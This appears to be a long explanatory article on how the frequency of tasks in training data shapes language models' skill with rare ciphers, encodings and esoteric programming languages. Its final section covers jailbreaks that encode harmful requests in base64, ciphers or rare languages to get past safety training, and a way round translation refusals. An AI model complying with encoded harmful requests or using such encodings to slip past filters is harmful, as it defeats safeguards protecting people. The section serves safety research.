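Small models could often convert common words, web addresses and error messages but had great trouble with random strings, which suggests that they had memorized familiar pieces. The larger models could also convert random strings that they can't have seen in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded 42 percent of random strings of about 130 characters and perfectly decoded 58 percent. But no model encoded any of the longest random strings, which were thousands of characters long.

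Success on random strings rules out memorization of whole strings, but a model could still have memorized short blocks. Letters and digits form only 238,328 three-character blocks, and the web contains a lot of base64. A 130-character string has 44 blocks, so a model that encoded each block correctly 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, would encode the whole string correctly about 41 percent of the time, which is close to Claude's score. Claude could therefore be applying a general rule, recalling memorized blocks or doing some of each.

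Either way, the benchmark tests new inputs in only one encoding, standard base64, which is very common. It can't show whether a model could use a variant with the 64 symbols in a different order.

### Learning a new code from examples

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested models on random codes that the models could not have practiced. Each code replaced some tokens in a text with others, so "school" might become "apple" every time it appeared. The models saw solved examples in a code, such as product reviews labeled positive or negative, and then had to answer a new question in the same code.

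A model could do fairly well by ignoring the coded words and reading the rest. To allow for this, Fang and colleagues also tested the models on text in which each occurrence of "school" became a different random word, which left no code to discover. They swapped words only with others of similar frequency, so rare replacements couldn't explain a difference. The table shows how many percentage points better the models did with the consistent code, after 20 examples:

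| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short texts | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Choosing the next sentence | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun means | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the gains are small but positive. With 50 examples, Llama's gain on Amazon reviews rose to 10.1 points, while its gains on the last two tasks fell to about 1 point. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate overall but gained no more from a consistent code.

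The models learned from the examples, but they may not have learned the code. If the code always replaces "love" with "today", a model can learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without connecting "today" with "love". This shortcut would work best on the sentiment tasks, where the gains were most consistent.

Fang and colleagues looked for signs of decoding inside Llama. As the number of examples grew, its later layers increasingly favored the replacement word over the original where the replacement appeared. This is consistent with decoding, but a model may also favor a word because the prompt has repeated it. The experiment is better evidence that models can learn new regularities than that they can read a new code.

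Breaking a code without solved examples is much harder. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to undo an unknown letter substitution in an unknown language and then translate the text. The translations were no better than those from a baseline with no useful information, and the model consistently guessed English when the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

### How variety produces a general procedure

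An experiment in *ALICE* (Shen and Smith, 2025) may help explain why practice on rot-13 doesn't teach rot-2. Shen and Smith trained an 85-million-parameter network to solve cryptograms, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another and the solver has to work out which. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible substitutions, and 25 of them are shift ciphers.

Shen and Smith kept the number of training examples constant and changed only how many different ciphers the examples used, from 10 to 10,000. A network trained on 1,000 ciphers did not reliably solve new ones, but a network trained on 1,500 solved them almost perfectly. The networks that failed on new ciphers had fitted their training examples faster than the others, which Shen and Smith interpret as a sign of memorization.

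If language models learn in a similar way, thousands more pages about rot-13 may help them with rot-2 less than a few pages on each of many shifts would. Ordinary web text has little of that variety, since three shifts account for most of the examples. There are far fewer than 1,500 shift ciphers, so that figure isn't a threshold for them. The network also had advantages that a language model lacks, since it trained only on cryptograms and its design forced it to decode a given symbol the same way throughout a message.

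Practice on one procedure can also make a different one easier to learn. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small networks on sequences produced by simple algorithms, then on other tasks. After training on correctly nested brackets, a network's accuracy at finding an item in a long list rose from 10 to 98 percent. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit of this kind of training, so the benefit came from their structure. No one type of sequence helped most with every task. The networks also trained on each new task before the test, so the gains show that a network can reuse what it has learned, but not that it can carry out an unseen variant immediately.

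### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also ask which training documents a model relies on when it answers a question. If the model has stored the answer, documents containing that answer should matter most, but if it has learned a procedure, the same documents explaining or demonstrating the procedure should matter for many different questions.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document would be impossibly expensive, so they estimated the effect of giving a document x slightly more weight in training:

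influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of its answer, L is its error on the document, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. The factors −H⁻¹ ∇L estimate how the document would change the weights, and ∇f converts that change into an effect on the answer. Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents this way for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

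For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Lower-ranked documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so absence from the collection does not fully explain the result.

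Documents that mattered for one mathematical question tended to matter for others of the same type, even though the numbers differed. When the models calculated the slope of a line, the influential documents often contained the formula or code that implemented it. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

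This is good evidence that models can learn a procedure and apply it to new numbers. The evidence is weaker for new variants, because different types of mathematical question mostly didn't share the same influence. By analogy, a page that demonstrates rot-3 might help a model with every rot-3 message but not with rot-2. Ruis and colleagues also chose tasks that the models already did well, and their 2.5 billion tokens were only a sample of the training text, so more influential documents may have been left out.

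Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning failures in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*. They gave a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model familiar tasks and less common versions of them, such as arithmetic in base 2. When the model wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell from 89.8 to 39.3 percent on the less common versions of formula tasks, and from 43.1 to 19.2 percent on those of counting tasks. Some of the less common versions were also harder because they used longer lists or larger numbers, so rarity can't explain the whole drop.

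For each wrong token, the researchers took the model's 20 most likely choices and checked whether it favored those that more often followed the preceding words in the pretraining text. They made similar comparisons with words in the question and in earlier steps. The words immediately before the error were the strongest influence for up to 67 percent of wrong tokens. In one case, the model gave a wrong count of 5 after "appearing", and "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase.

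Written steps even hurt performance on one common task. OLMo 2 scored 87.5 percent on capitalizing book titles in the usual way when it answered directly, but 26.7 percent when it wrote out steps. On an unusual version that involved capitalizing the last word, written steps raised its score slightly, from 47.8 to 53.1 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that the model could recall well-known titles directly and that the extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

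### Circuits inside the model

Researchers can also look for the circuit behind a skill, meaning the parts of the network and the connections between them that are enough to produce it. If the model uses the same circuit for common and rare cases, it probably has one procedure for both.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The model saw five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. All the words in a sequence came from one frequency band. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile.

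The circuits for common and rare words looked different but worked almost interchangeably. Connections that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect a real difference, since they found one in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

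Copying therefore seems to be a general procedure that these models apply to common and rare words alike. This agrees with White and Arase's finding that rare words do little harm to grammatical judgments. However, Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were, not how common the task was, and copying a repeated sequence is useful in almost any kind of text. Their results don't show that a model would use the same circuit for rot-13 and rot-2.

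Arithmetic circuits seem to be less uniform. Nikankin and colleagues argued that models add and multiply with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence for a more organized structure, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. The two accounts are compatible because a model may contain both heuristics and exact computation, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out.

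de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested whether an arithmetic circuit carries over when the same problem appears in words. They gave 13 pretrained models problems such as "44 + 22" in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. To find the units that mattered in each format, they compared each problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, then kept the top 1 percent. Overlap is the number of units that two circuits share, divided by the number in either:

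| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Makou and colleagues' circuits were interchangeable despite looking different, so low overlap alone would not prove that the models used a different procedure. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also found that neurons mostly responded to the same kinds of pattern in symbols, words and code within the circuit shared by all three.

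But de Varda and colleagues have stronger evidence from individual problems. When a problem written in words barely engaged the digit circuit, the models almost always got it wrong. When it engaged the circuit strongly, they were more likely to succeed but still often failed. The researchers confirmed the link by intervening on the units. In Spanish and Italian, though, the model's uncertainty about its answer predicted success better than the circuit's engagement did.

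Failure on an unfamiliar variant is therefore easier to predict than success. A model will probably fail if it doesn't use its existing procedure, and even if it does, it may still misread the new form or make a mistake in writing the answer.

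## What reasoning training changes

Most of the models in the experiments described so far either answered at once or wrote out steps because a prompt told them to. A reasoning model writes out steps unprompted, because reinforcement learning rewarded it for chains of thought that ended in correct answers. This could weaken the frequency effect in two ways. First, writing out steps can help with rare tasks, and GPT-4 did far better on rare shift ciphers when it wrote out each letter. Second, the reward depends on whether an answer is right, not on how often people write it, so a model that has to count 29 letters earns no reward for answering 30, the more common number.

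The effect of training-data frequency shrank, as o1's scores first showed. By mid-2026, the best model could solve nearly every problem in some very rare programming languages if it could run code, while weaker models with the same tools still failed most of the problems.

### o1 on the original tests

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and McCoy and colleagues ran it on part of their earlier test set. They left out the tasks with the most examples because each o1 answer was expensive, which left five tasks, each with a common and a rare variant: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, the temperature formula and sorting.

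All five earlier models showed large gaps on at least some of these pairs, but o1 scored about the same on both variants of each. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent. In the original study, GPT-4 scored 76 percent with first letters and 3 percent with second letters.

Scores this high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so the model had to compare at least the second letters. On these lists, o1 was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. For the ciphers, they used less probable sentences. While o1 decoded ordinary sentences about equally well from rot-13 and rot-12, it decoded odd or scrambled ones better from rot-13.

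They also compared the lengths of o1's chains of thought, which OpenAI disclosed in tokens while hiding the text. On shift ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare variant, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs, it used almost the same number for both. So o1 could sometimes make up for an unfamiliar variant by working longer. But rarity may not account for all the extra work, since shifting in the wrong direction still gives the right answer in rot-13 but not in rot-12.

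The effect of output probability was harder to remove. o1's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent on the least probable sentences to 92 percent on the most probable. It also did better on probable answers when it decoded Pig Latin, swapped articles and reversed lists of words. In all four tasks, it used fewer tokens when the answer was probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A model still writes each step by predicting likely text, and when it compares several lines of reasoning, it may be biased toward the one that leads to a plausible answer. That bias often helps, because most coded messages decode to sensible text, but it causes mistakes on the ones that don't.

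Models also seem to need more written reasoning in languages that are rare in their training data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied three smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They gave the models 250 grade-school math problems in 11 languages, cut off the chain of thought at different points and made the models answer immediately. Averaged over the cut-off points, the largest model scored 0.75 in English and 0.70 in Chinese, but 0.38 in Swahili and 0.39 in Telugu. Many of its early correct answers in English came before the written steps contained the answer. The averages exaggerate the difference in early answers, because a model that understands Swahili poorly will score lower at every cut-off point, including the last. On competition problems, the models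 rarely gave correct early answers in any language.

### Nine ciphers without instructions

The prompts for o1 named the cipher and explained how it worked. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, set a harder test in which the model had to work out the rule. They wrote 262 passages, averaging 134 characters, that imitate private records such as passport details, and encoded each one with nine ciphers. Each prompt showed three other passages in both plain and coded form, and the model had to decode a new one without any mistakes.

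They tested 18 models. The table gives the percentage of passages that four of them decoded. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are ordinary chat models, and DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are reasoning models:

| Cipher | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 32.4 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 59.9 |
| Atbash (a becomes z, b becomes y) | 14.9 | 58.8 | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| Polybius (letters become grid positions) | 2.3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 79.4 |
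| Vigenère (a keyword sets each letter's shift) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Reversed text | 28.5 | 10.7 | 63.9 | 14.9 |
| Swapped pairs of characters | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 32.1 |
| DualAvgCode (custom) | 0.4 | 24.0 | 5.0 | 50.4 |
| ParityShift (custom) | 1.1 | 13.0 | 58.2 | 12.4 |
| WordShift (custom) | 8.0 | 8.4 | 39.1 | 29.9 |
| Average | 9.9 | 25.9 | 45.1 | 40.6 |

The two DeepSeek models are the best evidence of what reasoning training adds, because DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model. R1 scored more than 40 points higher than V3 on rot-13, Atbash and Polybius, so its gains weren't limited to the most familiar cipher. On Polybius, V3 almost never succeeded, while R1 succeeded almost half the time. But R1 was no better than V3 at Vigenère or swapped pairs, and worse at reversing text. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often failed on simple ciphers because they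 overanalyzed them.

Familiarity explains only some of these scores. Vigenère is a famous cipher, yet no model decoded more than 8 percent of it, probably because the solver has to recover a keyword as well as the rule. Claude decoded 58 percent of the passages in ParityShift, a cipher that Li and colleagues designed. They didn't count how often each cipher appears in text, and the ciphers differ in difficulty, so their results can't isolate the effect of frequency as comparing rot-12 with rot-13 can. o1's best result on a custom cipher was on DualAvgCode, which resembles a puzzle that OpenAI used to demonstrate the model. It may have practiced similar puzzles, or it may simply be good at them.

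Much of R1's difficulty was in identifying the cipher. When the prompt named the algorithm, scores rose by 31.8 points for R1 and 14.5 for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, but only 5.3 for Claude. A low score on an unnamed cipher can therefore badly underestimate how well a reasoning model can apply a rule it knows.

The models also replaced words with synonyms, which no letter-by-letter method would do. To measure how much the models were guessing from context, Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 passages that were most predictable to another language model. Claude's accuracy fell from 59 to 25 percent and o1-mini's from 24 to 6 percent. We would expect this drop if the models relied heavily on the probability of the answer, though noise could also make a passage harder to decode for other reasons, such as breaking it into more unusual tokens.

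### What reinforcement learning can reinforce

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model produces at least occasionally. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training favors the ones that scored above the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n answers contains at least one success is

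1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 57 percent for a model that succeeds one time in ten, but only 0.8 percent for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand. If pretraining has taught a model almost nothing about a variant, reinforcement learning on that variant will be very slow to start. Developers can get around this by starting with easier versions. The model may also learn general habits from other problems, such as checking each step, that help with the rare variant. Such habits could explain o1's progress on second-letter acronyms, which developers seem unlikely to have trained it on.

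*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much reinforcement learning teaches a model and how much it draws out what the model already knows. The study used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On a set of competition math problems, the larger model scored 68.8 percent before training, 73.6 percent after training on a tenth of the available problems and 74.0 percent after training on all of them. On medical exam questions, the same three scores were 52.2, 72.9 and 75.2 percent. Such large shares of the gain from a tenth of the problems suggest that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge. This pattern did not hold on grade-school math for the smaller model, which gained nothing from a tenth of the problems but about 4 points from all of them.

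The gains also faded on less familiar problems. Chen and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems that were progressively less similar. The larger model improved by 7.25 points on the closest set but lost 2.5 points on the farthest. The smaller one went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. These losses amount to two or three problems out of 80, so they are weak evidence that training made the models worse. The steady decline in the benefit is stronger evidence that the gains shrink as problems become less familiar.

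The same study included counterfactual math problems, which replace a real rule with an invented one. For example, a problem might require addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The smaller model's score fell from 64.2 percent on ordinary problems to 36.0 percent on counterfactual ones, and the larger model's fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent. In one example, the model used the usual order of operations instead of the new one.

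We can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused these large drops, because Chen and colleagues did not report how the models did on the counterfactual problems before the extra training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those problems, and human reviewers judged about 5 percent of a sample unsolvable, too few to explain the drops. The results show that a small model can get good at math through reinforcement learning and still fall back on the usual rule. Larger reasoning models are much better at following altered rules, as GPT-5's results on altered arithmetic showed.

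### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

Programming offers a much harsher test of rarity. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems that a program can solve in any general-purpose language. The easiest include adding two numbers, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. They then asked five models to solve the problems in five languages that almost nobody uses:

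| Language | What a program looks like | Public repositories | Times fewer than Python | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that move along a tape and change its cells | 2,028 | 340 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 5,500 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of symbols read in any direction | 86 | 8,000 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Chains of basic functions applied to each other | 25 | 27,000 | 1.2% |
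| Shakespeare | Dialogue between characters in a play | 11 | 62,000 | 2.5% |

The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The table shows the highest score in each language across all models and five prompting methods. The models included GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, so these are failures by strong reasoning models. The prompts contained full documentation for the language, and a solution had to pass six tests.

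No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. The second level includes encoding a message with a shift cipher, which every leading model could program in Python. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The best method ran the model's program, showed the model the output and error messages, and let it revise up to five times. GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 20 easiest problems in Befunge-98 and 5 of the 20 easiest in Brainfuck this way.

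Sharma and Chopra describe two kinds of failure in GPT-5.4's first attempts. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, for example by moving to the wrong cell on the tape. It often recognized the right algorithm but made mistakes translating it. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100 percent of its programs broke the rules of the language and could not run. Its Whitespace programs contained visible characters, and its Shakespeare programs had characters speak before they had entered. Sharma and Chopra conclude that a model has to learn a language's syntax before it can make logic errors, and that the scarcity of training data determines which stage it has reached.

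This division is not clear-cut. The EsoLang-Bench project page, which presents the same benchmark, gives a different breakdown, in which 59 percent of the errors in Shakespeare and 93 percent of those in Befunge-98 occurred while the program was running. The repository counts don't fit the division well either. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, but the models could write runnable programs only in Befunge-98.

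### Rare, or hard by design?

The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so the models may have failed because the languages are hard rather than rare. Sharma and Chopra partly agree, since their description of the benchmark calls the exotic syntax a more important source of difficulty than the lack of training text.

They still argue that difficulty alone can't explain scores this low. AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and discovered new mathematics, which is far harder than adding two numbers. Models also stay accurate in Rust and other programming languages that are less common than Python but still widely used. And when models were tested on recognizing a certain type of mathematical function, their accuracy declined gradually as the functions became more complex, instead of dropping straight to zero.

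Simple problems become hard when the solution has to be in Brainfuck, and the comparison with mathematics doesn't address this objection. A Python program can add two numbers in one line, while a working Brainfuck program for the same problem, including negative numbers, was 24,500 characters long in a later experiment. The gap between Python and Brainfuck therefore combines rarity with a real difference in difficulty, unlike the gap between rot-13 and rot-2, which require the same steps. Rust is a better comparison, although its designers meant it to be practical.

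Sharma and Chopra accept that they have not proved the cause. They propose inventing a small language and training models on different amounts of it while keeping its syntax equally complex. This would be an injection experiment, like those with invented tokens, and would settle the question for models small enough to train repeatedly.

### Agents that write programs to write programs

The results changed dramatically when models could use tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents, which can edit files, run commands and test their own programs. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run as many tests as it liked and submit up to three solutions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda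 because its interpreter was too slow. These are the percentages solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
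| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems with tools, but no more than 9 of the 80 in any language without them. The weaker agents had the same tools but did little better in Brainfuck than the best models had done without tools. All six agents scored between 73 and 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test that uses real Python projects, so their results in a familiar language barely predicted how much they would differ in rare ones.

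Whitespace went from the hardest language to the easiest. A model that types its answer directly has to produce a long run of invisible characters without error. An agent can instead write a program to generate them, and Opus 4.6 did so before attempting the first problem. The earlier score of zero therefore probably came more from the difficulty of typing Whitespace than from a failure to understand it. This weakens Sharma and Chopra's claim that the score reflects scarce training data.

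The strongest agents used a similar method in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. In what Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming, the agent writes a program in a familiar language that outputs a program in the rare one. Nothing in the prompt suggested this. On the Brainfuck problem of adding two numbers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that tracked the tape position, named the cells and handled arithmetic digit by digit. That program generated the 24,500-character solution, and Opus reused its parts for later problems.

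To test whether this method caused the high scores, the researchers made the two best agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Generating Brainfuck from familiar languages other than Python also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

Even without metaprogramming, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, compared with 5 when it could revise each program five times. Unlimited testing and the chance to reuse earlier work seem to have helped considerably, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Testing did little to help the weakest agents. Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 whether it could run 3 tests per problem or an unlimited number.

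The weaker agents also needed more than the idea. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on Opus's approach, and then a small library of working code with no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
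| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the library, Sonnet matched Opus. Sonnet could already write good Python, but it couldn't build the connection between Python and Brainfuck. The library provided that connection, which turned most of each Brainfuck problem into a Python problem.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score could hide an effect of rarity, as o1's scores did on the original tests. Detecting any effect on newer models' scores will presumably require rarer languages or longer problems. Rarity may also still make these models do extra work, as it did with o1, even when they always reach the right answer.

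### How running code changes the effect

A model that can run code can replace a rare task with the common one of writing a short program. To decode a shift cipher, it can write a function that takes the shift as an input, so rot-2 is no harder than rot-13, even though few web pages contain messages in rot-2. If the prompt doesn't name the shift, the program can try all 25 and the model can pick the one that produces English. Addition in base 9 works the same way, with the base as an input.

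Code should also remove most of the effect of output probability. An interpreter returns "owl" as reliably as "own", because its output doesn't depend on which word is more likely to end the sentence. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, they suggested that a system could include parts that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a Python interpreter. The model could still make a mistake when copying the result into its reply.

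Frequency still matters in the steps the model performs itself. It has to recognize that a procedure applies, state the procedure correctly and write a program for it, and the agents that failed in Brainfuck show that writing the program can be hard. Code also helps only with procedures that someone can specify exactly, such as undoing a cipher. A program can't easily judge whether a sentence in a little-used language is polite. And many chatbots and automated systems run models without an interpreter, so the model has to decode the message in its chain of thought or while reading it.

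## Why safety training may cover less than capability

A model that can decode a message can also act on a request inside it. Suppose someone writes a harmful request in an unusual form, such as a cipher or a rare language. The outcome depends on whether the model understands the form and on whether its safety training still works there. A model's capability coverage is the set of input forms in which it can do a task, and its safety coverage is the set in which its safety training still governs what it does. The frequency effect gives a reason to expect the second set to be smaller than the first. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

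1. Pretraining gives a model skill in many input forms.
2. Safety training includes examples in only a few of those forms.
3. Safe behavior spreads to new forms less readily than skill does.
4. Therefore, there are forms that a model understands but in which its safety training doesn't govern its behavior.

Only the third premise is open to reasonable dispute. If safe behavior generalized as broadly as understanding does, safety examples in a few forms would be enough.

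### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's capability extends to some kind of input but its safety training doesn't. The paper attributes this to a difference in training data. Pretraining text is so large and varied that models learn to follow instructions in forms nobody planned for, including base64. Safety data probably contains few such unnatural-looking requests, so the model has had little training in refusing them and responds as it would to any other instruction it understands.

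Wei and colleagues distinguish mismatched generalization from competing objectives, a failure that can happen in ordinary English. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some requests make these goals conflict. The model may identify a request as harmful and still comply because its other training has a stronger effect. More varied safety data should help with mismatched generalization, but it may do little for competing objectives. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to be safe while also rewarding it for staying close to its pretrained version, so the conflict was part of the training objective itself.

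A model can also fail to refuse because it can't interpret the request. Wei and colleagues labeled a reply to a harmful request "unclear" if it was neither a refusal nor an answer. In rot-13, 62 percent of GPT-4's replies and 91 percent of Claude 1.3's were unclear. A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that safety training had almost no effect in rot-13, when mostly the models couldn't decode the text. Asking a harmless question in the same form helps to distinguish a lack of skill from a failure of safety training, because a model that can't answer it probably lacks the skill.

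GPT-3.5 couldn't follow instructions in base64, so it couldn't comply with harmful requests written that way. Its successor, GPT-4, could follow them, and it refused fewer harmful requests in base64 than in plain English, though it still refused most. The size of the drop is uncertain because the main test had only 32 requests and some versions of it changed more than the form of the request. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse, since each new skill adds to what safety training has to cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't read base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

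### Many forms in pretraining, few in safety data

In the injection experiments, OLMo models learned invented tasks from pretraining alone. This supports the first premise, which would be false if models could use only the forms that developers had trained them on in post-training. The premise needs "many" rather than "all" because GPT-4 failed on most shift ciphers. It also understates what newer models can do, because reasoning training and code interpreters have widened the range of forms they can use.

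Refuting the second premise would require showing that a developer's safety data includes most of the forms its model can use. Olmo 3's safety data is narrow and falls far short of that. Ettinger and colleagues reused prompts from an earlier project, Tülu 3, and had DeepSeek-R1 write new replies with chains of thought. Outsiders can't check the safety data of commercial models in the same way.

Safety training data is narrow partly for practical reasons. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) note that open safety datasets are mostly in English, that native speakers are expensive to recruit for such work, and that a well-trained model will often refuse even to translate a harmful request. They got around the refusals by replacing the harmful words with neutral labels, translating the rest and filling in the gaps afterward. From 2,500 English requests, they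 produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages. So a developer could fairly cheaply extend safety training to many more languages.

Encodings differ because nobody can write safety examples in every possible cipher. But Shen and Smith's network could solve new cryptograms once it had practiced on enough different ciphers. If refusals generalize similarly, safety examples in a varied sample of encodings might be enough. The argument about encodings therefore depends on the third premise.

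### Whether refusals spread as far as skill

Researchers can test the third premise by writing harmful requests in forms that are absent from the safety data, keeping only those the model demonstrably understands, and comparing its refusal rate with the rate for the same requests in plain English. If the rates matched across a wide range of forms, the premise would be false.

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer some of the best evidence that safety training may cover less than capability, and an explanation of why this might be so. They trained two versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model to refuse harmful requests, one on 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless examples and the other on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless examples. Even the smaller set was enough to make the model refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but both versions did poorly on four kinds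 of request that were disguised or framed in an unfamiliar way.

To explain this, they borrow an informal bound from research on how learning carries over to new data:

failure on new forms ≤ failure on training forms + *d* + λ.

Here *d* measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request internally, and λ is the error that remains regardless of training. More examples in a familiar form reduce the first term but don't necessarily reduce *d*. Wang and colleagues found that in one of the model's later layers, plain harmful requests were well separated from harmless ones, while disguised requests were mixed in with the harmless ones. They conclude that a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model relies on superficial cues, which disappear when the form of the request changes.

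They also argue that the model already had the knowledge it needed. They sampled up to 128 replies to each request and counted the model as safe if at least one was safe. With 128 samples, the failure rate on the unfamiliar requests fell by an average of 60 percent. This test is very lenient, because a model that gives a safe reply only 2 percent of the time would pass it about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92), and a confused reply could count as safe. The result shows that the model could give safe replies, but not that it was close to giving them reliably.

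Their second experiment is more persuasive. They trained the model to reason through written safety guidelines before answering, instead of refusing immediately, and it then handled the unfamiliar forms much better. The third premise may therefore describe a particular way of teaching safety rather than safety training in general.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar method for the company's reasoning models. The developers first train a model to reason, without safety data. They then give the model written safety rules with relevant requests and collect chains of thought that apply the rules. Next, they remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on those chains of thought, so that it has to recall the rules. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a scorer that is given the rules.

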